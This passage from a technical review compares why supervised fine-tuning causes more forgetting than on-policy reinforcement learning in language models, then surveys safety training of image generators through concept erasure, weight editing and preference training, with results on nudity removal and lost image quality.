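If its examples come from a target policy $\pi^*$, SFT minimizes the forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ minimizes the reverse KL to its own target, the reweighted base model $\pi^* = \pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)/Z$. The second result takes a short derivation. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the base model cancels out:

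$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_0} + \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}\right] = -\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\theta$, so maximizing $J$ minimizes the reverse KL.

The two directions reward different behaviour when a model cannot match its target exactly. Suppose that the target produces A and B 49.5 percent of the time each and C 1 percent of the time, and that a model has only two possible settings:

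| Setting | A | B | C | Forward KL, nats | Reverse KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Evenly spread | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favours the even spread because it heavily penalizes a low probability for any output the target often produces. Reverse KL favours the concentrated setting because it penalizes outputs the target rarely produces. Researchers call the first behaviour mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

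This reasoning implies that reinforcement learning should forget more than SFT, since a mode-seeking method can stop covering old peaks. Chen and colleagues observed the opposite in language models and used a simulation to investigate why.

### A simulation with one peak or two

They replaced the language model with a probability curve over a single number. The target curve had two bell-shaped peaks. The peak centred at −3, which held 75 percent of the probability, stood for the old ability, and the peak centred at 3.5 stood for the new task. They scored each ability from 0 to 1, as the share of its peak that the model's curve overlapped. Training stopped when the new task's score had risen by 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

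In the first version, the model was a single bell curve that started at −3.2. By the time it had learned the new task, its overlap with the old task had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL, which is SFT's objective, and by 0.70 with reverse KL. Forward KL therefore caused slightly less forgetting, as the usual reasoning predicts. A single bell curve can't be centered on both tasks, but forward KL widened it, so slightly more of it still covered the old one.

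In the second version, the model started with two peaks, one at −3.5 and a smaller one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the smaller peak to the new task and left the old peak largely in place, while forward KL moved probability away from the old peak and reduced its overlap by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peaked curve because they already have many different behaviours.

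The smaller peak had to move 3 units in that test. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance to between 4 and 6 units, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. The distant target may be more relevant to safety training, at least on prompts where the base model rarely produces a safe output.

The simulation has two weaknesses as an explanation. In the two-peaked test, forward KL learned the task at a learning rate of 0.15, whereas reverse KL used 0.01. Forward KL failed to learn the task at 0.01, and Chen and colleagues tried no rate in between, so part of the forgetting may come from the larger steps. The second weakness is that forward KL trained only on samples from the new peak, whereas the target for reverse KL appears to have been the whole curve, including the old peak. If so, only the reverse KL objective rewarded preserving the old ability.

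The derivation assumes that both methods have the same target, but in most comparisons SFT trains on another model's answers. Self-SFT, which trains on the base model's own correct answers, comes closer to a fair test. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their GRPO runs, so $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. $\pi^*$ is therefore practically the base model restricted to correct answers, the distribution Self-SFT samples from. Self-SFT still forgot far more than GRPO.

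This seems to favour reverse KL. However, Self-SFT stored at most five answers per prompt, too few to represent the distribution well. Iterative-SFT also minimizes a forward KL in every round, yet it forgot little once the answers were fresh. The direction of the KL therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Wrong answers and selective updates

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in how reinforcement learning weights its updates. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on seven sets of questions in turn. Besides GRPO, they used two methods that subtract a different baseline from each answer's reward. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and ReMax subtracts the reward of the answer the model gives when it always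 chooses the likeliest token.

The table gives the results in percent. Forgetting is the average drop from each task's best score, in percentage points. MMLU-Pro is a general knowledge exam that the model took with instructions to reason before answering.

| Model | Average on the seven tasks | Forgetting | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.5 | – | 47.5 |
| SFT | 54.0 | 10.4 | 30.6 |
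| GRPO | 60.0 | 2.3 | 48.3 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | 3.8 | 35.4 |

Sampling from the current model does not guarantee retention. ReMax does this and still lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro, though it gained a point when the model answered without reasoning first, so the knowledge was probably still there. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because SFT used ten times the learning rate of the other methods and learned some tasks much better. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, the score rose from 21.8 percent to 62.2 percent with SFT but only to 41.3 percent with GRPO.

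Lai and colleagues have explained their results in two ways. One, quoted in Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, is that the variance of the reward scales the updates, so that uncertain samples do less damage to weights that matter for old tasks. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent and 0.0475 at 95 percent. But GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, so the squared advantages in any group with mixed results average 1, however small the variance. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, yet it caused roughly as much forgetting as GRPO. Reward variance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason on-policy training forgets less.

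In their June 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues instead propose selective updates as the explanation. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt whose answers all earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps pushing the model towards the reference answer even when it has already learned the task or has no chance of learning it. They say this explanation is empirically motivated but that they have not proved it.

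Their evidence for it is indirect. They trained models separately on prompts that the base model sometimes answered correctly and on prompts that it never did. Accuracy on the second kind rose at first and then declined, but this measured learning, not the loss of old abilities. They also removed the prompts that the model failed on all of a few attempts. Forgetting should have fallen if those prompts caused it, but it rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, and the average score fell from 60.0 to 57.5 percent.

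Shenfeld and colleagues understood the proposal as a claim about negative examples, meaning wrong answers that training makes less likely. They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models, fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

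1–0 Reinforce multiplies the gradient by 1 for a correct answer and by 0 for a wrong one. SimPO resembles DPO but needs no frozen copy of the base model. In the version they used, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - 1\big),$$

where $y_c$ is a correct answer and $y_r$ a wrong one from an external model. 1–0 Reinforce retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, and SimPO did about as badly as SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the presence of wrong ones. The test covers only one task and one small model, but it bears directly on offline preference training such as DPO, because it suggests that adding rejected outputs to fixed data does not prevent forgetting.

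The similarity between 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO is largely expected mathematically, because subtracting a baseline gives wrong answers a negative weight without changing the average step. Negative examples therefore mostly reduce noise in on-policy training. With fixed data they do change the average step, so the SFT and SimPO results are more informative than the Reinforce and GRPO results.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, which uses the raw reward and no advantage estimate. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points:

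| Model | Training task | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

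They conclude that the advantage estimate affects how much a model learns and that on-policy data protect it from forgetting. The MMLU and Countdown results fit this, although REINFORCE also learned less there. The results on IFEval, the instruction-following task, fit less well. Llama gained about as much with REINFORCE as with SFT but lost more than twice as much. Qwen lost 2.9 points and gained 5.7 with REINFORCE, a higher ratio of loss to gain than with SFT, where it lost 5.6 and gained 24.2. Noisy updates can apparently cause some forgetting even when the data are on-policy.

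### Removing the KL penalty

The KL penalty is an obvious candidate because it is meant to keep the model close to a reference model. Chen and colleagues repeated their GRPO runs with the penalty's coefficient at zero instead of 0.05. Learning and forgetting stayed about the same for every model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues also used no KL penalty in their GRPO runs. On-policy training can therefore preserve abilities without one.

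The results of Lai and colleagues suggest that leaving out the penalty has risks. Without it, GRPO averaged 59.5 percent on the seven tasks, close to the 60.0 percent it averaged with the penalty. But training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart it several times from the model saved after the previous task. The reported scores come from the attempts that worked.

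The model trained without the penalty also did worse on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, when it reasoned before answering. It scored 74.2 percent, against 86.6 for the base model and 88.5 for the model trained with the penalty. When it answered directly, it scored 87.6 percent, better than the base model's 82.2, so testing with only one style of prompt would have missed either the loss or the gain.

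### Small or sparse weight changes

Reinforcement learning might also forget less because it leaves most of the model's weights nearly unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. Between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights stayed unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6 to 15 percent after SFT. The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, but partly from the same model families, so it adds little independent support.

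To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with those weights frozen. The resulting models did at least as well as the originals, and every weight was within 0.0001 of its value in the original model.

Whether training changes few weights seems to depend on how familiar the training data are to the model. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8 to 68.8 percent. SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91.2 percent unchanged. DPO left 81.4 percent unchanged in a model already trained with SFT on similar data, but only about 7 percent in models without that SFT. SFT and offline training can therefore produce sparse changes too. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse changes may help to preserve abilities, but they did not measure forgetting.

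Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own runs to rounding. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, and rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap. At a learning rate of 0.000001, common optimizers move a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step. About 60 steps in the same direction would have to add up before the stored value of a 0.02 weight changed. If the software rounded after every step, the value would never change. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

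On this account, some weights stay unchanged because the updates are small, and their staying unchanged does not itself reduce forgetting. The frozen-weight experiment is consistent with this, since freezing weights that would hardly have moved should make little difference.

Small updates might still explain the retention, but weight change was a poor predictor of forgetting in the ParityMNIST experiments. Even the Fisher-weighted distance, which emphasizes changes that affect the old task, explained only 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. This is also evidence against the idea that on-policy training mainly spares the weights that old tasks depend on, at least in that small network. The same weight change may also do more harm in one model than in another. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites 2025 work by Springer and colleagues on how longer pretraining could make models more sensitive to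 changes in their weights.

### Overriding confident predictions

Wolfe describes another explanation, from the developers of Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT). They found that SFT data contain many "confident conflicts", which are tokens to which the model gives a low probability while giving another token a very high one. A model's own samples rarely contain them, because a model that gives one token a 98 percent probability will write something else only 2 percent of the time.

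Such tokens produce large gradients. Suppose the model gives a token in the training text a probability of 1 percent. If it gives another token 98 percent, the gradient at the network's output has a length of about 1.39. If it instead spreads the remaining probability evenly over 99 tokens, the length is about 1.00. In the first case, the update also has to overturn a strong existing preference, which may disturb whatever else relies on it.

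When the EAFT developers left confident conflicts out of the SFT loss, forgetting fell significantly. Their method gives more weight to tokens where the model is more uncertain. The reduction in forgetting fits the finding of Wu and colleagues that leaving out improbable tokens protects a model against forgetting. Both results suggest that a limited number of tokens cause the harm from offline data, and that developers can find these tokens and leave them out.

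Safety training may not be able to use this remedy fully. If a model is about to comply with a harmful request, the first word of a refusal is a confident conflict, because the model assigns a high probability to a different word. Leaving the refusal word out of training would remove part of what the training is supposed to teach.

### Supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) present the most serious challenge to the on-policy explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from poorly chosen settings, and they reran some of those experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches.

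Joshi and colleagues retested the worst case in Chen and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU, where SFT had lowered scores on other tasks by 38.5 points. They first used their best reconstruction of the original settings and reproduced the pattern of heavy forgetting with SFT and little with GRPO. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU, exceeded that of the original SFT run, and lost essentially nothing on other tasks. Each result was an average over three runs. The SFT data still came from another model, so on-policy sampling can't be necessary for retention in this case.

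They found similar effects in the experiments on self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen an expert's answer. When Qwen 2.5 7B was trained to use software tools, gentler SFT settings lowered accuracy on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the old abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the drop is one question. In another experiment, a model learned science and then tool use. Gentler SFT in the second stage preserved its science and general abilities about as well as self-distillation did.

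In Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs, the model learned the task less well with a lower learning rate, but the two results may be compatible. Training at a tenth of the rate for ten epochs instead of two takes five times as many steps, but the total movement of the weights is only half as large if step size is proportional to the rate. Smaller batches also give more steps for the same data. With 12,000 examples and two epochs, a batch size of 128 gives about 190 steps and a batch size of 16 gives 1,500.

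Poor tuning explains some published comparisons better than others. Lai and colleagues gave SFT a learning rate ten times that of reinforcement learning, so better tuning might considerably shrink the gap in forgetting they found. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and four batch sizes, and compared only the best trade-offs. Their reinforcement learning runs used similar rates, from 0.00001 to 0.00005, and still forgot less. A higher nominal rate for SFT therefore does not explain that gap, although SFT might have done better below the lowest rate they tried.

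Other researchers still report heavy losses from SFT. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. Such results show that SFT with ordinary settings can cause large losses, but not that those losses were unavoidable.

On-policy methods also need tuning. Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation could cause heavy forgetting at high learning rates, though it tolerated a wider range of settings than SFT did. For both methods, the settings that scored best on the new task sometimes caused a large loss of old ability for a marginal gain. The researchers therefore chose settings by the gain on the new task minus the drop in old ability, $\Delta_g - \Delta_d$. By this rule, a model that gains 19 points and loses 1 ranks above a model that gains 20 and loses 10.

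Joshi and colleagues mostly compared off-policy SFT with self-distillation, and included reinforcement learning only when they reran Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their results therefore show that off-policy SFT can retain abilities, but not that it generally matches well-tuned reinforcement learning. Tuning SFT also requires tests of the abilities the developer wants to keep. Joshi and colleagues report that a small subset of these tests is usually enough to choose good settings, but a developer who leaves out an important ability may not notice its loss. A method that works over a wider range of settings is safer in that situation, even if careful tuning could make SFT just as good.

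## Offline safety training of image generators

Joshi and colleagues showed that a language model can keep its abilities through offline training with gentler settings. For image generators, Kumar and colleagues label concept erasure, SFT and DPO as offline. But these methods work quite differently, and the damage ranges from almost nothing to a complete loss of recognizable images.

### Concept erasure by fine-tuning

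Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the concept to remove. Its aim is to make a picture $x$ rarer the more it looks like the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $P_0$ is the base model's distribution and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. For a network that predicts noise, this becomes the training target

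$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_0(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_0(x_t, t)\big].$$

The bracket holds the difference that the concept's name makes to the base model's prediction. ESD trains the model to move the opposite way.

Gandikota and colleagues train the model for 1,000 steps. In each step, the model partly denoises a picture for a prompt such as "nudity". A frozen copy of the base model then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program combines these two predictions into a target and moves the trained model's prediction towards it.

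ESD is only loosely offline, because the current model generates the partially denoised images used in training, as in on-policy distillation. Only the teacher stays fixed. If ESD causes forgetting, stale samples are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

ESD does cause some. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew 796 pictures with exposed body parts for the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. ESD cut this to 134. Gandikota and colleagues then had nudity-erased models draw ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and checked whether a classifier still recognized them:

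| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed (%) | Fall in object accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 7 |
| 3 | 88 | 14 |
| 10 | 92 | 34 |

Removing the last few points of unwanted content did a lot of harm to the model's other outputs, and erasing whole object classes did more. Across ten models, each with one class removed, average accuracy fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on the removed class and from 78.2 to 63.2 percent on the other nine. Removing "French horn" lowered accuracy on the other nine from 75.8 to 49.4 percent.

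The damage also depends on which weights ESD trains. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, through which text enters the network, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those pictures nearly untouched. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also warns that ESD-u can significantly degrade other concepts. Despite this damage, Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude pictures never mention nudity.

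### Editing the weights directly

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method with no training loop. In cross-attention, two matrices turn each prompt word's embedding (a list of numbers) into a key, which determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and a value, which determines what it contributes. UCE rewrites both matrices so that "nudity" produces the output that an empty prompt produced before the edit.

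For each old matrix $W_0$, the new matrix $W$ minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2,$$

in the form that Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use. The first term redirects each erased concept $c_i$ to a substitute $c_i^*$. The second keeps the outputs for a list $P$ of preserved concepts, and the third keeps the whole matrix close to the old one. Every term is a square, so a formula gives the best $W$ at once, and the edit takes less than a minute.

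The same formula shows how erasing one concept disturbs another. Suppose that there is one erased concept $e$, that the preserve list is empty, and that all embeddings have length 1. The output for any other concept $d$ then changes by

$$(W - W_0)\,d = \frac{e \cdot d}{1 + \lambda_2}\; W_0\,(e^* - e).$$

Every concept shifts in the same direction as the erased one, by an amount that depends on how similar the two are ($e \cdot d$). With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the erased concept moves 91 percent of the way to its substitute. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 moves 73 percent of that distance, and a distant concept with a similarity of 0.1 moves 9 percent.

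A preserve list mostly protects the concepts on it. Putting the neighbour on the list with $\lambda_1 = 1$ cuts its shift to 14 percent, and the erased concept still moves 81 percent of the way. But a second neighbour that is not on the list, also with a similarity of 0.8 to the erased concept and with a similarity of 0.64 to the first neighbour, still moves by 65 percent.

Gong and colleagues found that after UCE erases "nudity", some other embeddings still produce nude pictures. Their method, RECE, calculates an embedding $e'$ for which the edited matrices give nearly the same output as the original matrices gave for "nudity". It erases $e'$ as well, then looks for another. On I2P, a detector found 186 exposed body parts in the UCE model's pictures and 66 in the RECE model's.

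At first, erasing these extra embeddings badly damaged pictures of unrelated things. Gong and colleagues therefore penalize the length of $e'$, because erasing an embedding of length zero would not change the matrices. With that penalty, three rounds take about three seconds and do little measured harm.

### Safe pictures for unsafe prompts

The most direct offline method is SFT on unsafe prompts, each paired with a safe picture. The loss is the usual noise-prediction error, with a noised copy $x^S_t$ of the safe picture as the input and the unsafe prompt $p^U$ as the text:

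$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x^S_t, p^U, t) \rVert^2.$$

Nothing in this loss refers to any other prompt, so developers who want to protect harmless prompts have to add examples of them.

There is less direct evidence on this method than on the others. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, describe SafeGen, a version that trains the generator to blur unsafe pictures. They suspect that training on blurred pictures could harm the generator's general ability, but they did not test this.

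A related method, concept ablation, replaces the safe picture with the model's own prediction for a harmless "anchor" prompt. When Gong and colleagues used it to fine-tune all the weights of the denoising network, it removed more nudity than UCE but also changed pictures of everyday scenes more.

### Preference training on synthetic pairs

In *AlignGuard* (ICCV 2025, earlier called *SafetyDPO*), Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use DPO to make an image generator safer. They start from a list of 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. For each concept, a language model writes short captions describing unsafe scenes, then rewrites each caption without the harmful content. The generator draws a picture for each caption. This gave 23,690 pairs, of which they used 15,690 for training.

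For diffusion models, denoising error takes the place of a picture's probability in the DPO loss. Let $\Delta(x, p)$ be the current model's error on picture $x$ with prompt $p$, minus the base model's error. The loss for a preferred picture $x^+$ and a rejected one $x^-$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, p) = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[\Delta(x^+, p) - \Delta(x^-, p)\big]\Big),$$

and AlignGuard adds two such losses together:

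$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^S).$$

The first trains the model to prefer the safe image $x^S$ over the unsafe image $x^U$ when the prompt is unsafe. Used alone, it teaches the model to ignore prompts. The second trains the same preference on the safe prompt $p^S$, for which the base model would have generated $x^S$ anyway.

Liu and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter for each category and merge the seven into one. They report these results, with the base model's score first and the trained model's second:

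| Generator | Unsafe pictures (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51 → 7 | 69.77 → 70.96 | 33.52 → 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51 → 12 | 70.45 → 71.99 | 34.99 → 34.13 |
| SDXL | 49 → 9 | 68.90 → 75.20 | 35.60 → 34.67 |

The unsafe share comes from held-out prompts in the team's own data set. On the human-written I2P prompts, it fell from 36 to 11 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The FID and CLIP scores come from 3,000 COCO captions. FID is higher with so few pictures, so these values are not comparable with those from the usual 30,000. Safety training worsened the scores slightly for the two older generators and more for SDXL, at least on FID. SDXL's pictures also became slightly less varied, while those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed as varied as before.

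Rewriting a caption can change much more than the harmful part. Liu and colleagues' instructions even allowed the language model to reverse a sentence's meaning, as long as the result was positive. Park and colleagues noticed that pairs made by swapping words often differ in background and other irrelevant details, so training on them does not isolate what should be removed.

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) makes its training pairs by editing unsafe pictures. It generates a picture for "naked", adds noise until it is three quarters of the way to pure noise, and denoises it with guidance towards "dressed" and away from "naked". This removes the nudity but keeps the general layout. DUO then trains the generator on both pictures with DPO, leaving the cross-attention layers unchanged so that the removal does not depend on wording. About 64 pairs were enough, and more brought little improvement.

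DUO blocked nearly 90 percent of attempts to produce nudity with prompts that attackers had optimized to get around safety training. At the stronger of two recommended settings, FID on COCO went from 13.52 to 13.59 and the CLIP score from 30.95 to 30.84, which is practically no change. Violence was harder to remove without degrading other images. FID was 13.37 with a mild setting but rose to 18.28 with a stronger one.

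### Where the damage comes from

The best-supported explanation for this forgetting is that concepts share weights. The algebra of UCE implies this for a single matrix, and the results for ESD show it in whole networks, where removing one object class made the model worse at generating nine others. Saha et al. and Amara et al. found the most damage in concepts close to the removed one, as the algebra predicts.

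A second suspect is the use of one substitute picture for many prompts. If every unsafe prompt leads to the same picture, the model can reduce its loss by ignoring the words, and this habit may spread to harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues tried different preferred pictures for unsafe prompts, which comes close to a test:

| Preferred picture | Unsafe pictures (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
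| Black picture, the same for every prompt | 21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| The unsafe picture with a warning sign on top | 16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe picture | 7 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The black picture had the worst scores in every column, which fits the suspicion. But a black rectangle is also unlike anything the base model draws, and that difference could explain the result equally well. Using one ordinary photograph, such as one of a beach, as the substitute for every unsafe prompt would help separate the two explanations.

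Third, the data meant to protect old abilities may cover too few of them. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase up to 1,000 artists' styles and put the rest of the 1,000 on the preserve list. After 100 erasures, the CLIP score on COCO fell from 31.32 to 30.08. After 500, it was 21.06, and FID had risen from 14.49 to 72.40, so preserving the other 500 artists evidently did not protect the everyday scenes in COCO.

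Two fine-tuning methods, AdvUnlearn and Receler, also penalize changes on a set of retained concepts. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed Receler to keep its effects local. Both methods still caused large losses on concepts outside the target in the tests by Saha's and Amara's teams, described earlier. Gaps in the retained set are a plausible explanation for these well-documented losses, but neither team varied the set to test this.

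Choosing which concepts to preserve is partly guesswork. According to *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024), the UCE team asked ChatGPT which ones to preserve. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes a recent method that uses 200 auxiliary prompts to steer updates away from other concepts. Upman et al. (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, look for an erasure direction that avoids what the retained concepts rely on, but someone still has to choose those concepts.

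### What the protections achieve

Preservation losses have the clearest support. When Liu and colleagues removed AlignGuard's preservation loss, which applies to safe prompts, FID worsened from 70.96 to 74.82 and the CLIP score fell from 32.32 to 30.78. The share of unsafe outputs also rose from 7 to 16 percent, so in this case preserving quality did not conflict with removing unsafe content.

DUO needed a preservation loss too, even though DPO has a KL penalty built in. Without one, strong settings made the model's pictures for COCO captions unrecognizable. A likely reason is that DPO compares the current model with the base model only on the stored pictures, so very little holds the model in place elsewhere. Park and colleagues added the term

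$$\lVert \epsilon_0(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T) \rVert^2,$$

which keeps the network's prediction the same when its input is pure noise. They apply it only there, because at later stages it could also protect the unsafe content. With this term, the same strong settings gave plausible pictures at a similar level of safety.

Replay mixes old material into new training. AlignGuard's second loss is a form of replay because the base model generated the safe pictures. A thesis, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025), tested replay outside safety by teaching Stable Diffusion five new subjects in turn, including a particular dog and a toy. The method stored compressed versions of earlier training pictures to reuse later. After the model learned the fifth subject, its pictures of the first scored 77.59 percent for resemblance, 14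 percent higher than the baseline methods. Choosing stored examples at random worked better than choosing those most similar to the current subject, which may mean that broad coverage matters more than similarity.

Another protection penalizes changes to important weights. Selective Amnesia, a 2023 method by Heng and Soh, borrows elastic weight consolidation from research on continual learning. This adds the penalty

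$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2,$$

where $\theta_{0,i}$ is a weight's original value and $F_i$, its Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's outputs depend on it. In Gong and colleagues' tests, Selective Amnesia cut the number of exposed body parts from 646 to 163. Its FID, measured against the base model's own pictures, was 17.34, the worst of the six methods they compared, and RECE's was 2.82. Its CLIP score fell by less than a point, so some of that distance may be a change of style. This was one run by a rival team at the recommended settings, but it gives no sign that the penalty protects better than simpler methods.

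Low-rank adapters limit how much training can change. The rank of a LoRA adapter is the number of independent directions in which it can alter a weight matrix. Liu and colleagues tried four:

| Rank | Unsafe pictures (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 68.68 | 32.87 |
| 4 | 7 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| 8 | 3 | 73.42 | 31.91 |
| 16 | 3 | 77.67 | 30.99 |

Higher adapter ranks improved safety up to a point but steadily lowered quality. Going from 8 to 16 lowered quality without improving safety, so a developer who picked the largest adapter would cause avoidable forgetting. A high learning rate can do similar harm. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD with a high learning rate disrupted the model's ability to draw meaningful text inside pictures.

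### How far the methods differ

ESD-u and UCE reduce image quality far more when they have to remove many concepts. When Liu and colleagues gave them only the names of the seven harm categories, both kept most of their quality. When given the names of all 723 concepts, the CLIP score fell from 33.52 to 19.01 with ESD-u and to 3.06 with UCE. The UCE model then produced unsafe pictures for only 2 percent of the test prompts, probably because it could hardly produce a recognizable picture of anything. AlignGuard handled the same 723 concepts, but it had thousands of pictures to learn from, while the other two methods had only names.

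In one of their side experiments, Liu and colleagues trained adapters on the same stored pairs and changed only how they merged them. Averaging the adapters left FID at 69.83 and the CLIP score at 33.40, almost exactly the base model's values, with 14 percent of pictures unsafe. Merging them with TIES worsened the scores to 79.79 and 28.85, with 9 percent unsafe. Adding the adapters together as "task vectors" ruined the generator's output, with an FID of 179.60 and a CLIP score of 4.80. The training data were offline and identical each time, so their source cannot explain why one model kept its quality and another collapsed.

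Offline safety training therefore does not always cause heavy forgetting. It is harder to say whether it always causes some forgetting, because most of the favourable results were measured on COCO captions. The nudity-erased ESD model with $\eta = 1$ had a better FID on COCO than the base model, 13.68 against 14.50, yet its accuracy on ordinary objects had dropped by 7 percent. AlignGuard and DUO may have similar losses that COCO does not reveal. Park and colleagues checked some harmless lookalikes, such as ketchup and strawberry jam after removing violence, and report that DUO preserved them well compared with earlier methods. They also concede that DUO may affect harmless things that look too much like the target.

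For image generators, the first premise holds for some offline methods and settings but fails or nearly fails for others. The second premise, that the damage comes from data the current model did not produce, has much weaker support. None of these experiments replaced stored images with ones from the current model while keeping everything else the same. ESD also damages the model even though it trains on partly denoised images that the current model produces.

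## SafeDiffusion-R1: online reinforcement learning for safe images

Offline safety training can leave an image generator's other abilities almost intact or leave it unable to draw a recognizable picture, so the case for online training depends on its results on similar tests. Kumar and colleagues have Stable Diffusion v1.4 draw pictures for unsafe and harmless prompts throughout training, score each picture and update the model with GRPO. The trained generator draws very little nudity. Whether it kept its other abilities is less clear, because its score improved on one test of general quality and got much worse on another.

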